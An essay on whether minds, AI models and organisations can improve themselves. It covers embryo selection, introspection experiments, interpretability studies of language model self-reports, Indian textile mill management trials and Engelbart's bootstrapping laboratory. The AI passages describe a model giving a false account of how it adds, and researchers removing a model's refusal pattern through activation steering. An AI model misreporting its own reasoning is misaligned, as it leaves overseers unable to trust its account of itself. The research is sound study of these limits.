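A child from an embryo selected in 2026 is unlikely to do independent research before about 2050. By then, other scientists will have spent about 25 years improving embryo selection.

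Their help could still be valuable, because a small rise in average IQ greatly increases the share of people with very high IQs. If everyone gained 7 points, the share above 145 would roughly quadruple, from about 0.13% to 0.56%. But only about 2 in 100 American births result from IVF. Even if all those parents selected for IQ and their children gained the full 7 points, the number of people above 145 would rise by only about 6%.

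Side effects are another reason to go slowly. The same gene often affects several traits, which geneticists call pleiotropy, so selecting for one trait can unintentionally change others. Bostrom and Sandberg's question of why evolution had not already made the change also applies here. Choosing among a couple's own embryos is fairly safe in this respect, since any of them could have been conceived naturally, but five rounds of strong selection in the same direction would be riskier.

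The American Society for Reproductive Medicine says clinics should not yet offer polygenic screening as a service, even for diseases, and that anyone who performs it should do so only under a research ethics board's supervision. It places selection for intelligence outside the scope of reproductive medicine. Choosing embryos for certain characteristics is illegal in the United Kingdom and India, where Nucleus has limited its services, according to the encyclopedia entry *Nucleus Genomics*.

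ASRM worries about the child as well as the test's accuracy. Parents who have paid for a high score might push a child towards some opportunities and away from others, and so restrict what ethicists call the child's right to an open future. Supporters of selection can reply that parents with ten embryos have to choose one anyway, and that a random choice is no kinder to the child. That is a reasonable defence of one couple's choice, but it does not justify a research programme that creates children to find out which genetic changes work.

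Software developers run such programmes every day. They can produce a thousand variants of a program, test them overnight and delete all but the best. A trial on a child lasts decades, the child cannot consent to it, and nobody can restore an earlier version if the result is disappointing. Even a government that permitted everything would have to wait for the children to grow up, and ASRM points out that nobody can know the long-term accuracy of today's scores until then.

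### Whether a better child is self-enhancement

Parents who select an embryo do not become more intelligent themselves. If self-enhancement means raising one's own ability, they have not enhanced themselves but produced a better successor, like a pianist who teaches a gifted pupil.

Embryo selection looks more like self-enhancement if the thing being improved is a family or a species. Nucleus's founder takes this view in a sales pitch that Komando quotes: "AI is rapidly getting smarter. Now, humanity can, too." Good also took this view in his remark about breeding people if machines reached a ceiling. Yudkowsky's contrast between a growing culture and a nearly fixed brain would need revising, because culture would have begun to change the brain. In *Optimized Offspring*, D'Agostino (2026) describes embryo editing as tightening the feedback loop between cultural and biological evolution.

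An AI that helps to train its successor raises the same question. The old model's weights do not change, so it has not enhanced itself, but the company that owns both models has become more capable. The practical difference is that the successor starts with more than a child does. A child inherits genes but no knowledge, and needs about 20 years to learn what its parents' generation knows. A new model can learn from its predecessor's output during training and use the same tools and notes as soon as it is running.

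## How well people and language models can observe their own thinking

Parents can choose an embryo without knowing how genes build a brain, but an adult who wants to redesign their own mind would seem to need some idea of how it works. People often say self-enhancement has gone so slowly because we don't understand what we are trying to change. An AI's makers could let it read all its weights, but that would help only if it could also work out what they do.

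### False explanations of one's own choices

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. In one experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered word-association questions. Students who had learned the pair "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such cues, learning the related pairs raised the share of expected answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but almost none mentioned them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

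In another study, 52 passers-by picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings, which were in fact identical. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

People also attributed their reactions to things that had not affected them. Students read a harrowing scene from a novel, either with or without a passage describing a baby's messy crib. The passage made no measurable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86% of those who read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted much the same effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour much as an onlooker would, by looking for a plausible cause, and are right when that cause happens to be the real one.

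Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. The shoppers may also have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that introspection is supposed to reveal the process of deciding, not what triggered it. That may defend introspection as philosophers define it, but it is little help to people who want better judgment, because they need to find the influences they haven't noticed.

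These experiments show only that a group was wrong on average. Any one student who named Tide may have done so because of their mother. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to detect such errors in individuals. The experimenters showed each of 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

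Participants noticed the switch at the time in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. The figure rose to no more than 26% when it included those who said afterwards that they had noticed something. In the other trials, people explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by praising a feature that only the substituted face had. Raters who did not know which trials involved a switch found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as those from trials without one. But a few participants gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as the woman's smile, when the woman in the photograph they were now holding looked solemn.

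Johansson and colleagues named this effect choice blindness. A year later, *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presented such experiments as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work. According to *People confabulate with high confidence*, later experiments produced the same effect with economic, political and moral choices, which matter more to most people than strangers' faces.

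People do much better when they can see the possible reasons for their choices. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran five studies with 1,144 people. Some made 100 choices between pairs of homes that differed in nine ways, such as size, kitchen quality and traffic nearby, and then reported how much each feature had mattered. The researchers worked out the real weightings from the choices. On average, the reported and real weightings had a correlation of 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another, where 1 would be a perfect match. Decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes. For choices between films, the correlation was 0.57.

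Nisbett and Wilson's theory suggests that an onlooker should be able to judge the weightings behind someone's choices as well as the person choosing. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed other participants all of someone's choices and paid them for accurate guesses about the weightings. The onlookers' correlations were lower than the choosers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so the choosers probably knew something that their behaviour did not reveal. However, the choosers had an advantage over the people in the older experiments, because the instructions told them to pay attention to how they chose.

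This kind of self-knowledge can improve decisions. A house-hunter who realises that they care too much about kitchens can correct for it. But they still don't know how their neurons combine nine features of a house into a preference, and they would probably need to know that to make the process itself faster or more capable.

### Studying a microchip as if it were a brain

If people can't observe their own neurons through introspection, neuroscientists might still understand them from outside, given enough data. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this idea on a system that engineers already understood completely, the MOS 6502. This 1970s processor ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope, mapped the connections among its 3,510 transistors and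 built a simulation accurate enough to run old games. Jonas and Kording could use the simulation to record every transistor at every moment, which nobody can do with the neurons of a human brain.

They began by removing transistors one at a time and checking whether the simulated chip could still start *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing some of the others stopped only one game. Those transistors do simple jobs, such as adding binary digits, which one game happened to need at that point, but a neuroscientist who found neurons like them might conclude that they were specialised for that game.

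Other standard methods misled them in similar ways. Some transistors switched on more often at certain levels of screen brightness, as cells in the visual system do, although they had no direct role in setting the brightness. Averaging activity over regions of the chip produced rhythms much like brain waves, but these were by-products of the computation. A method that looks for patterns across all the transistors picked out the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory, but it did not reveal how the chip fetches, decodes and carries out an instruction, which computer science students learn in an introductory course.

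Jonas and Kording's simulation was too slow to play the games, so they studied only how the games started up. They could have learned more by running simpler programs designed to isolate one function. But the 6502's complexity can't be the reason the methods failed, because engineers understand the chip. Engineers know what to look for because they have concepts such as "register" and "adder", and neuroscientists don't yet have equivalents for most of the brain.

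Biologists published a nearly complete map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, but the wiring alone has not been enough to build a simulation that behaves as the worm does. The map did help to explain some reflexes. To learn how the worm backs away from a touch, for instance, researchers traced the path from its touch sensors towards its muscles, then killed cells along the way with a laser to see which ones mattered. But the map does not show whether a connection excites or inhibits the next cell, and it leaves out chemical signals that drift between neurons with no direct connection. When researchers stimulated the worm's neurons one by one in 2023, the responses often differed from predictions based on the wiring.

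### What language models report about themselves

Language models can also give fluent but wrong explanations of their own thinking. In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced how one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. One group of internal signals estimated the total, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

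Claude had probably learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, and had developed its own way of adding because that helped it predict the right answers. Nothing in its training required its explanation to match its method. Like Nisbett and Wilson's students, it gave the explanation that an onlooker would find plausible.

A model that wrongly explains how it does arithmetic may still be able to observe its own thinking in other ways. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) tested whether Claude models noticed concepts planted in their activations. Activations are the numbers that a network calculates while it processes a particular text, whereas its weights stay the same from one text to the next. To isolate the concept "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it answered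 a request to talk about bread, and subtracted the average activations for requests about other words. He then added the difference to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, in which he told the model that he might plant a thought and asked whether it detected one.

Claude Opus 4.1, the best performer along with Opus 4, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the most effective strength and position. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported a planted thought before mentioning the concept, so it could not have inferred the thought from its own text. In 100 trials with nothing planted, the standard Claude models raised no false alarms. Planting concepts also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions. Most trials still failed, including one with "ocean" planted in which the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean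 remains calm and undisturbed."

Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the switched photographs. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's side of the conversation and asked the model whether it had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident. But if he also planted the concept of bread in the model's activations from before the word, it tended to accept the word as intentional and make up a reason. The model was apparently checking the word against some trace of its earlier activity, which most of Johansson's participants failed to do with the photographs.

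Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the planted-concept experiment on two large models with public weights, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using 821 concepts. At the best position, Qwen reported a planted thought in 54% of its coherent answers and Llama in 32%, again with no false alarms when no concept had been planted. But neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any position. When Qwen named a wrong concept, its answer was "apple" three times out of four, whatever the researchers had planted. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the models detect something unusual and then make up what it is, much as Nisbett and Wilson thought people do.

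In 29% of trials at one of the better settings, Qwen claimed to feel as though it had hands. The results also depend heavily on wording. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), giving a Llama model a document about introspection lowered its accuracy from 75% to 38%, while the same kind of document helped Qwen models.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that even detecting something unusual amounts to introspection. They added trials in which an odd prompt, rather than a change to the activations, pushed the model towards a concept. Four models often mistook these for planted thoughts, even though the instructions explained the difference. They also point out that a very simple program could report "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number got too large, and would usually be right without having any representation of its own thinking. Such a report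 could still be useful to a system trying to improve itself, but it would not show what to repair.

### Being able to read the weights

A language model's reports about itself are therefore no more trustworthy than a person's, and probably less. Its advantage is that researchers, or the model itself if they allow it, can examine its weights and activations directly. They can record any number in the network, change it and run the same text again. Jonas and Kording had the same access to their chip, but their methods did not adequately explain how it processed information.

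Interpretability is the field that tries to work out what the numbers do. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where the company publishes much of this work, opens with the remark that "nobody really knows how they [large language models] work internally". A common technique is to train a second, more readable network to imitate part of the model. This second network breaks the activations into features, patterns that often correspond to something recognisable, such as "a number ending in 6". Researchers then trace how some features switch others on or off. In the 2025 study that included the addition example, this technique gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried.

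*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced how Google's Gemma 3 27B detects planted concepts. By default, a set of "gate" features late in the network pushes the model to deny detecting one. Earlier features respond to a wide range of disturbances and suppress the gates when enough of them are active. Naming the concept depends on largely separate mechanisms in later layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's finding that models often detect a thought but misname it.

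The ability comes from training on pairs of better and worse answers. Before Gemma had any training as an assistant, about 40% of its responses reported a planted thought, whether or not there was one. Macar and colleagues tested another model, using versions its developers had released from several stages of training, and found that reliable detection first appeared when it was trained on these pairs.

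Assistant models learn to deny having thoughts, so the researchers also removed the pattern of activity associated with refusing requests. This raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from zero to 7.3%. When they instead added a single trained set of numbers to the activations, detection rose by 75 percentage points on concepts not used in the training, without more false alarms.

This is impressive progress on one narrow behaviour, but the account is incomplete because the 4,500 features explained only about 62% of the variation in how often the model detected different concepts. A self-improving AI would have more need of an account of how a model plans a proof or designs an experiment, and nobody has a comparable one for either. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an essay that accompanies a book on the dangers of advanced AI (*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*), warns that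 models like ChatGPT could remain hard to understand even after decades of study, because the machinery behind a single behaviour might be scattered across a thousand places in the network.

### Whether a mind can fully understand itself

Some people think the obstacle is logical, so better tools could never remove it. In *Recursive self-improvement is an incoherent idea* (2026), a blogger asks the chatbot Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether an AI could see its own code from outside, as a programmer does. The chatbot replies that this is "Gödel's problem restated in engineering terms", and that some part of any system must always be invisible from within.

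Gödel's theorem shows that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements about arithmetic unprovable. This limits a program that will change itself only after proving that the change is beneficial, but it does not stop a program from reading its own code. Programmers have written many short programs, called quines, that print their own complete source code. The logician Stephen Kleene proved a more general result: for any calculation that one can do on a program's code, there is a program that does it on its own code.

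A better version of the argument is that a brain has no room for a complete working model of itself, because that model would have to include a model of itself, and so on. Language models have a similar difficulty. If one had a trillion weights and could take in a million numbers at a time, it could read only a millionth of its weights at once.

But improving a system rarely requires a complete model of it. An eye surgeon can restore someone's sight without knowing how the brain recognises faces, and a programmer can speed up a slow function without reading the rest of the program. Macar and colleagues made a large change in Gemma after working out a small part of it. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* adds that intelligence need not be as messy as today's language models. Programmers wrote the chess computer Deep Blue by hand and understood all of it. An AI that could not understand itself might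 still be able to design a more orderly successor.

Outside records also help people and programs study things too large to hold in memory all at once. Nobody can hold the whole design of an airliner in their head, but engineers can work from drawings, and chess players can find their own bad habits by going through old games. A program can keep an exact copy of all its weights on a disk and process them a little at a time.

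A program can also study a copy of itself, pausing the copy, disabling a part and restoring it afterwards, while the original carries on working. No living person can do this with their own brain, though a mind running as software could. The system then doesn't have to observe itself while it works, but it still has to turn unlimited observations into an explanation, the problem Jonas and Kording faced.

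### What it costs to improve without understanding

Improvement doesn't always require self-knowledge. Evolution produced the human brain without understanding anything, and AI developers train networks they can't explain. But improvement without understanding usually takes a great many trials. Natural selection took more than 500 million years to get from the first nervous systems to human ones, and most variations along the way were useless or harmful.

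Training is so much faster because it is only partly blind. Finding which way to adjust each of a trillion weights by changing one at a time and measuring the error would take a trillion runs of the model. Backpropagation, the standard method, uses calculus to find all trillion directions with roughly the computation of three runs. It doesn't require anyone to know what a weight means, but it does rely on knowing exactly how the error depends on each one, which people had to work out first.

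Backpropagation also doesn't help much with decisions that can't change by tiny steps, such as which practice tasks to include or how to connect the layers. Ten yes-or-no decisions make 1,024 combinations, and testing them one after another would take nearly three years if each needed a day-long training run. A researcher who understood the system well enough to know that the decisions didn't affect one another could find the best combination with 11 runs, one as a baseline and one for each change.

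A blind search also improves only the traits it measures, and other traits may get worse, as with embryo selection. Someone who understands why a change works can sometimes predict where it will do harm and can reuse the idea elsewhere, whereas a blind search has to start again for each new improvement.

### A proposed threshold for introspection

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, propose that lasting recursive self-improvement requires a minimum level of introspection. They start from the mathematician John von Neumann's work on machines that build other machines. He thought that a machine below a critical level of complexity could build only something simpler than itself, while a machine above that level could build others as complex as itself or more so. His self-reproducing machine needed a working part and a tape with a description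 of the whole.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that self-improvement has a similar threshold, which a system crosses when it can obtain and use a sufficiently complete description of the part it is improving. They use Kleene's theorem to construct a program that recovers its own code, runs it inside a simulated computer and tries out changes there. They also prove that no procedure can decide, for every possible change, whether it is an improvement.

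Zhang and colleagues use "introspection" to mean something different from what Lindsey tested. A model that never noticed a planted thought could still qualify by loading a copy of its own weights and experimenting on it, if it could describe the weights well enough to know what to change. They say the description need not list every weight. They conclude that current models have only "quasi-introspection", because nothing shows that these models have complete access to themselves or the authority to change everything they would need to.

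As evidence that current systems are below the threshold, Zhang and colleagues point out that most self-improvement loops soon stop producing gains. Models that revise their own answers tend to level off after a few rounds, and without outside feedback they often make their reasoning worse. But a lack of introspection is only one possible cause. A model with perfect self-knowledge could also level off if it had no reliable way to check its answers. Zhang and colleagues themselves acknowledge that models trained repeatedly on their own output can lose variety and accuracy, which could also happen to a model with perfect self-knowledge.

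The threshold is also hard to test, because nobody can measure whether a description is "sufficiently complete". Zhang and colleagues call introspection a "candidate necessary condition" for complete, autonomous self-improvement within their formal setting. That is much narrower than claiming that nothing can keep improving without introspection. Evolution, for example, kept improving nervous systems for hundreds of millions of years without any description of them.

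## Management change in Indian textile mills and Engelbart's research laboratory

A factory owner can walk round the factory, read its records and question its staff more easily than anyone can inspect their own brain. The owner can also replace the machines, the rules and the staff. Yet many badly run firms stay that way for decades, so access and authority are not enough to make a firm fix itself.

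### An experiment with 17 firms

In *Does Management Matter*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013) tested whether better management would make 17 Indian textile firms more productive. The firms were family-owned and family-run, and wove cotton near Mumbai. On average, they had about 270 employees and had been in business for 20 years. According to J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, the factory floors were often dirty and disorganised, and 19% of the workforce did nothing but check cloth and mend faults.

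Before the experiment, 93% of the plants due to receive help already recorded defects in their cloth. But only 29% monitored the defects daily or by type, and none had a standard way of acting on the records. A faulty loom could keep spoiling cloth for weeks because the workers who mended the cloth had no way to get the loom fixed.

The researchers randomly chose 11 firms to receive free help from an international consulting company and used the other six for comparison. Consultants spent a month studying plants in both groups and recommended changes from a list of 38 practices that are standard in American, European and Japanese factories. They then spent four more months in the 11 treatment firms helping to make the changes. Managers began to service looms before they broke down, label the yarn in storage, and meet every day to trace defects to their causes. Consultants kept visiting the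 comparison plants to collect data, so attention alone is unlikely to explain the results. Trials of memory training use active control groups for the same reason.

The treatment plants adopted another 38% of the listed practices, and the comparison plants another 12%. Relative to the comparison plants, output rose by 9.4% and defects fell by about half. Productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labour, machinery and materials, rose by 16.6% within a year. The researchers could only estimate the extra profit, at about $325,000 a year per plant, because the firms would not show them their accounts.

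J-PAL thinks the owners hadn't made these changes years before mainly because they lacked information, though it calls the evidence speculative. Owners had often never heard of the less common practices, such as daily factory meetings. They knew about simpler ones, such as recording defects, but didn't expect them to increase profits. Some said their quality was already good, which may have been true by the standards of neighbouring mills. The consultants usually persuaded owners by servicing a few looms as a trial and showing them the results. After that, the main obstacle was time, since the owners already worked 68 hours a week on average.

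Competition did not force the mills to improve either. A 50% tariff kept out most foreign cloth, and the better-run firms could not easily expand because their owners trusted only relatives with important decisions. The number of a director's brothers and sons predicted the firm's size much better than the quality of its management did.

### What the firms kept

Management experts disagree about what happens after consultants leave. On one view, associated with Toyota, good management starts a cycle of continuous improvement, because each practice makes the next one easier to add. A mill can't control its stock of yarn, for instance, until it records what goes in and out. Others expect firms to drift back to their old habits, and a rule of thumb at one large consulting company was that changes last about three years.

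To find out, Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues went back to all 17 firms in 2017 for *Do Management Interventions Last* (2018). The table shows the average share of the 38 practices in use at the plants that took part.

| Plants | 2008 | 2011 | 2017 | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 25% | 60% | 46% | 40% |
| Comparison | 28% | 40% | 32% | 66% |

Every treatment plant had improved by 2011 but slipped back somewhat by 2017, and none had entered a cycle of continuous improvement. But they lost less than the researchers and consultants had predicted. They started 3 percentage points behind the comparison plants and were still 14 points ahead in 2017.

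Plants that started recording defects by type, servicing their looms regularly or clearing out old stock never stopped. These practices had obvious, early benefits. Plants more often gave up daily meetings about defects, which took managers' time, and written procedures displayed beside the machines. In the treatment plants, the arrival of a new plant manager accounted for well over half of the practices abandoned. Across all the firms' plants, managers dropped about a third of the abandoned practices because they decided they weren't worth having.

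Management practices spread within firms but hardly at all between them. Owners copied what worked to their other plants, and by 2017 those plants were as well managed as the ones the consultants had helped. No comparison firm said it had learned anything from a treatment firm.

By 2017 the treatment firms had 51% more looms per worker than they would have had without the programme, judging by the comparison firms. Bloom and colleagues estimate that this made each worker about 35% more productive. They inferred output from its relationship with looms in a survey of 113 mills, rather than measuring it directly. The estimated benefit was larger in 2017 than in 2011, but with so few firms, the increase could be due to chance.

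The treatment firms also hired more consultants of their own accord and adopted more marketing practices, which the programme had not covered. This resembles far transfer in memory training. It is also the experiment's best sign of recursion, since firms that had improved once did more to improve again. The effect was evidently too weak to stop the original gains from fading.

### Why a firm cannot simply rewrite itself

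The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) that most of a firm's knowledge is in its routines, which its members remember mainly by carrying them out. Each employee knows their own part and which signals to respond to, but nobody knows the whole. Much of the knowledge is also tacit, meaning people can use it but can't fully put it into words. A manager can therefore rewrite the manual without changing what anyone does. In the mills, practices that depended on a particular manager often ended when that manager left. An organisation that uses AI models for some of its work, such as Anthropic in 2026, has more of its know-how in files that it can copy.

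Routines also depend on one another. Suppose a mill earns 100 a day. Recording defects by type costs it 2 in clerks' time, and a daily meeting about defects costs 3 in managers' time. Neither saves anything alone, because nobody uses the records without the meeting and managers have nothing to discuss without the records. Together they save 15 in spoiled cloth. The mill earns 98 with the records alone, 97 with the meeting alone and 110 with both. An owner who tries one change at a time and keeps only those that raise earnings will reject both.

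Jan Rivkin, a professor of business strategy, studied larger versions of this problem in *Imitation of Complex Strategies* (2000). In his model, a firm makes N decisions, and the value of each depends on K of the others. When K is zero, the firm can improve each decision separately. As K rises, more firms get stuck as the mill did, and mistakes in copying a successful rival hurt the imitator's performance more.

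Suppose a firm copies 38 practices and has a 95% chance of getting each one right. If the practices work independently, it will get about 95% of the benefit on average. Its chance of copying all 38 correctly is 0.95³⁸, or about 14%. If every practice depends on all the others, anything short of a perfect copy is worth no more, on average, than a random combination.

The mills usually began with the easiest changes and benefited from them straight away, so many practices must have been useful alone. But the treatment plants, which adopted more practices, also kept a larger share of their gains, as one would expect if practices support one another. The sample is small enough that this could be chance.

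Experience with one method can make it harder to switch to a better one. In *Organizational Learning* (1988), Barbara Levitt and James March called this a competency trap. A weaver might produce 100 metres of cloth a day with a familiar method and 80 with a new one. After three months' practice, the new method would produce 130. A firm that compares the two after a fortnight will choose the old method, get better at it and have less reason to switch next time.

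March's *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991) describes a computer simulation of an organisation. Members learned from its shared beliefs, which in turn changed to match those of the members who were right most often. When members conformed quickly, the organisation ended up knowing less, because people gave up unusual but correct beliefs before anyone else could learn from them. Some staff turnover helped by bringing in new beliefs. But a newcomer is more useful to a firm that has settled on mediocre practices than to one that has just learned better ones. In the Indian mills, new managers did more harm than good, probably because the better practices were recent and uncommon in the industry.

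Inertia has benefits too. The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued in *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984) that customers and investors favour organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they do. Doing things the same way every day makes this possible but also makes an organisation hard to change, so the organisations that survive tend to be the ones with the most inertia. A major reorganisation disrupts the old routines before the new ones work properly, and may put the firm out of business. Software developers can avoid much of this risk by leaving the old version running while they test a new one. A mill can do this only on a small scale, as when the consultants tried out maintenance on a few looms.

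An organisation is made up of people, some of whom may lose from an improvement. Daily yarn records make it harder for a plant manager to steal. Better cloth needs fewer menders, and the follow-up estimated that the programme had reduced employment by more than a fifth, though this result was not statistically significant. People who expect to lose may hide information or go on strike, a problem that a programmer doesn't face when deleting a slow function.

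General Motors (GM) faced several of these difficulties at once. In 1984 it reopened a closed factory in Fremont, California, as a joint venture with Toyota, which ran the plant and mostly rehired its former workers. Within about two years the plant was among GM's best for quality and productivity. Jeffrey Liker, an engineer who has written extensively on Toyota, told the radio programme *This American Life* in 2010 that a GM vice president had then ordered a manager to photograph every square inch of the plant and make another factory look the same. But photographs could not show why a worker at Fremont felt safe stopping the assembly line to report a fault. GM took well over a decade to adopt many of Toyota's methods across the company.

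### Copying a factory exactly

Some firms do copy themselves accurately. Intel, the chip maker, used to let engineers at each new factory adjust the manufacturing process, and the share of chips that worked often fell for months after a process was transferred. Under its "Copy Exactly" method, the new factory reproduced everything at the original that might affect the chips, including equipment, settings and pipe layout. C. J. McDonald, an Intel engineer, reported in 1998 that new factories using the method could match the original's results almost from the start.

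The method addresses Rivkin's problem because engineers who don't know which details depend on which can copy them all, much as a program can copy a neural network's weights without knowing what they mean. But it discourages local improvements, because an engineer with a better idea has to get it approved and introduced at every factory that uses the process. Intel was also copying a factory, which is easier to specify than the research group that invents the next process, and the research group matters more for recursive self-improvement.

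### Engelbart's plan

Douglas Engelbart, an electrical engineer, tried to improve a research group directly. In 1951 he decided to spend his career helping people deal with complex and urgent problems. He set out his plan at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California, in a report called *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962). He argued that a lack of intelligence probably did not limit people's effectiveness. The ability to solve problems also depends on physical tools, the language and symbols people think with, their working methods, and their training in all of these. He proposed to redesign the whole system around the computer.

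Yudkowsky later described the human brain as a nearly fixed improver working on a growing body of culture. Engelbart had counted tools and methods as part of the improver, so it could become more capable while the brain stayed the same. He did not think this had to wait for an explanation of how mental processes work.

Engelbart recommended starting with computer programmers. Their work was easier to measure than most, since a program either runs or doesn't. They also wrote in languages that computers could process, unlike ordinary English, which computers could do little with. Above all, his researchers would need to write many programs, so better tools for programmers would help them build the next set of tools. He called this the plan's "basic regenerative feature", and later "bootstrapping". The Doug Engelbart Institute, which promotes his ideas, says he considered this strategy more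 important than any of his inventions.

He later divided an organisation's work into three activities, explained in the Doug Engelbart Institute's *The ABCs of Organizational Improvement*. The A activity is its ordinary business, such as weaving cloth. The B activity improves how people do A, for instance by introducing a daily meeting about defects. The C activity improves how they do B, perhaps by finding a quicker way to test a new practice and spread it to other plants. Most organisations do very little C. The Indian consultants did B for the mills, which lost much of their capacity for it when the consultants left.

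A better C activity does not guarantee that improvement will keep speeding up. A firm that halves the time it takes to test each change can try twice as many a year, but its rate of improvement will rise no further unless those changes also help with testing. Engelbart chose tools for planning, writing and sharing knowledge partly because A, B and C activities all need them.

### A laboratory that used its own tools

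ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, began funding Engelbart's research in 1963, and NASA and the Air Force later contributed. In *Workstation History and the Augmented Knowledge Workshop*, Engelbart (1986) recalls spending an unproductive first year trying to use a computer hundreds of kilometres away in Santa Monica. By 1965 his group, which became the Augmentation Research Center, had its own computer and had developed the mouse while systematically searching for the best way to point at things on a screen.

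The group's main product was the oN-Line System (NLS), which let users write, rearrange and link documents and show the same material in different ways. From 1966 the programmers wrote and documented all the code for NLS in NLS itself. *A Research Center for Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart and English, 1968) describes a computer that served twelve workstations at once, at a time when most programmers had no screen. In December 1968, Engelbart demonstrated the system at a conference in San Francisco, in a 90-minute presentation that later became famous.

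The clearest example of bootstrapping came in 1970, when the laboratory had to move NLS to a new type of computer, the PDP-10, which it didn't have yet. The programmers used NLS on their old machine to write the new version, translated it there into PDP-10 code and sent it over the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, to a PDP-10 in Utah for testing. They could do all this from one workstation. Engelbart says the work took a remarkably short time and credits both NLS and the network, but he gives no figures.

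The laboratory also began keeping the Journal, a permanent, searchable archive of its messages and documents, which grew to more than 30,000 entries in five years. The Journal made some of the laboratory's routines much easier to inspect than those of an ordinary firm, and historians have since used it to trace how the group fell apart.

### Why the group broke up

Several of the people who had built NLS left Engelbart's laboratory in 1970 and 1971 for Xerox PARC, a new research centre nearby. *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory* (Bardini and Friedewald, 2002) links their departure to a marked slowdown in the group's technical work on the ARPANET. The laboratory kept their code but lost much of their understanding of it.

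Those who stayed disagreed about what the laboratory was for. In 1967 Engelbart had volunteered to run an information service for the ARPANET, which dismayed many of his staff. He hoped the network's users would adopt NLS and become the next, wider group in the bootstrapping process. Most users wanted something more like a library, and they could get simpler electronic mail from other programs.

The laboratory's research also conflicted with its service to customers. Richard Watson, one of the laboratory's managers, wrote in a 1973 memo that customers needed a stable, finished system, while the researchers kept changing it. He admitted that the staff often misunderstood users' needs because they thought of those needs in terms of what NLS could do. Elizabeth Feinler, who ran the information service, complained that colleagues treated it as a foster child.

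Engelbart tried to redesign the human side of the laboratory as well. In January 1972 he divided the staff into four discussion groups and required each to meet for at least two hours a week. People used the meetings to complain about unclear goals and about Engelbart's habit of surprising them with new ideas. A consultant concluded that relationships with the leader dominated the laboratory more than they did most workplaces. Some of the staff then turned to Erhard Seminars Training, a confrontational self-help course, and Engelbart offered to pay half the fee.

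Bardini and Friedewald treat this episode as a turning point, but their main source for it is a fictionalised account by Jacques Vallée, who had worked at the laboratory. In *Bootstrapping*, a review of Bardini's book on Engelbart, Bernstein (2024) is uncomfortable with this reliance but notes that the laboratory's own records support the book. The complaints about goals and leadership are in those records, so they are better evidence than the story of the seminars.

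### Whether the loop failed or lost its support

Bardini and Friedewald say that ARPA stopped funding the laboratory in 1974. Engelbart says that support continued until 1977, but that from 1974 it went increasingly to projects other organisations had chosen, so his own programme virtually stopped. The staff kept growing, from about 18 in 1969 to 45 in 1976, as more of them worked for outside customers. SRI sold the system to Tymshare, a commercial computing company, in 1977.

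Loss of funding ended the programme, but it can't explain why the work had run into trouble by 1972. In 1974 the laboratory made its own tools worse by giving up its fast local displays so that staff would have to use the same slower service as their customers. This may have taught staff what customers put up with, but it also slowed work on the next version.

It is also unclear whether the loop ever sped up. Engelbart's group used its tools to build better ones, but much of the gain came from better hardware that the laboratory had not made. NLS moved to more powerful computers in 1965, 1968 and 1970, and the timing depended on grants and on what manufacturers had to sell. Nobody compared the laboratory's programmers with a similar group that used ordinary tools, or measured whether each round of improvement took less effort than the one before, so it is not known whether the gains compounded.

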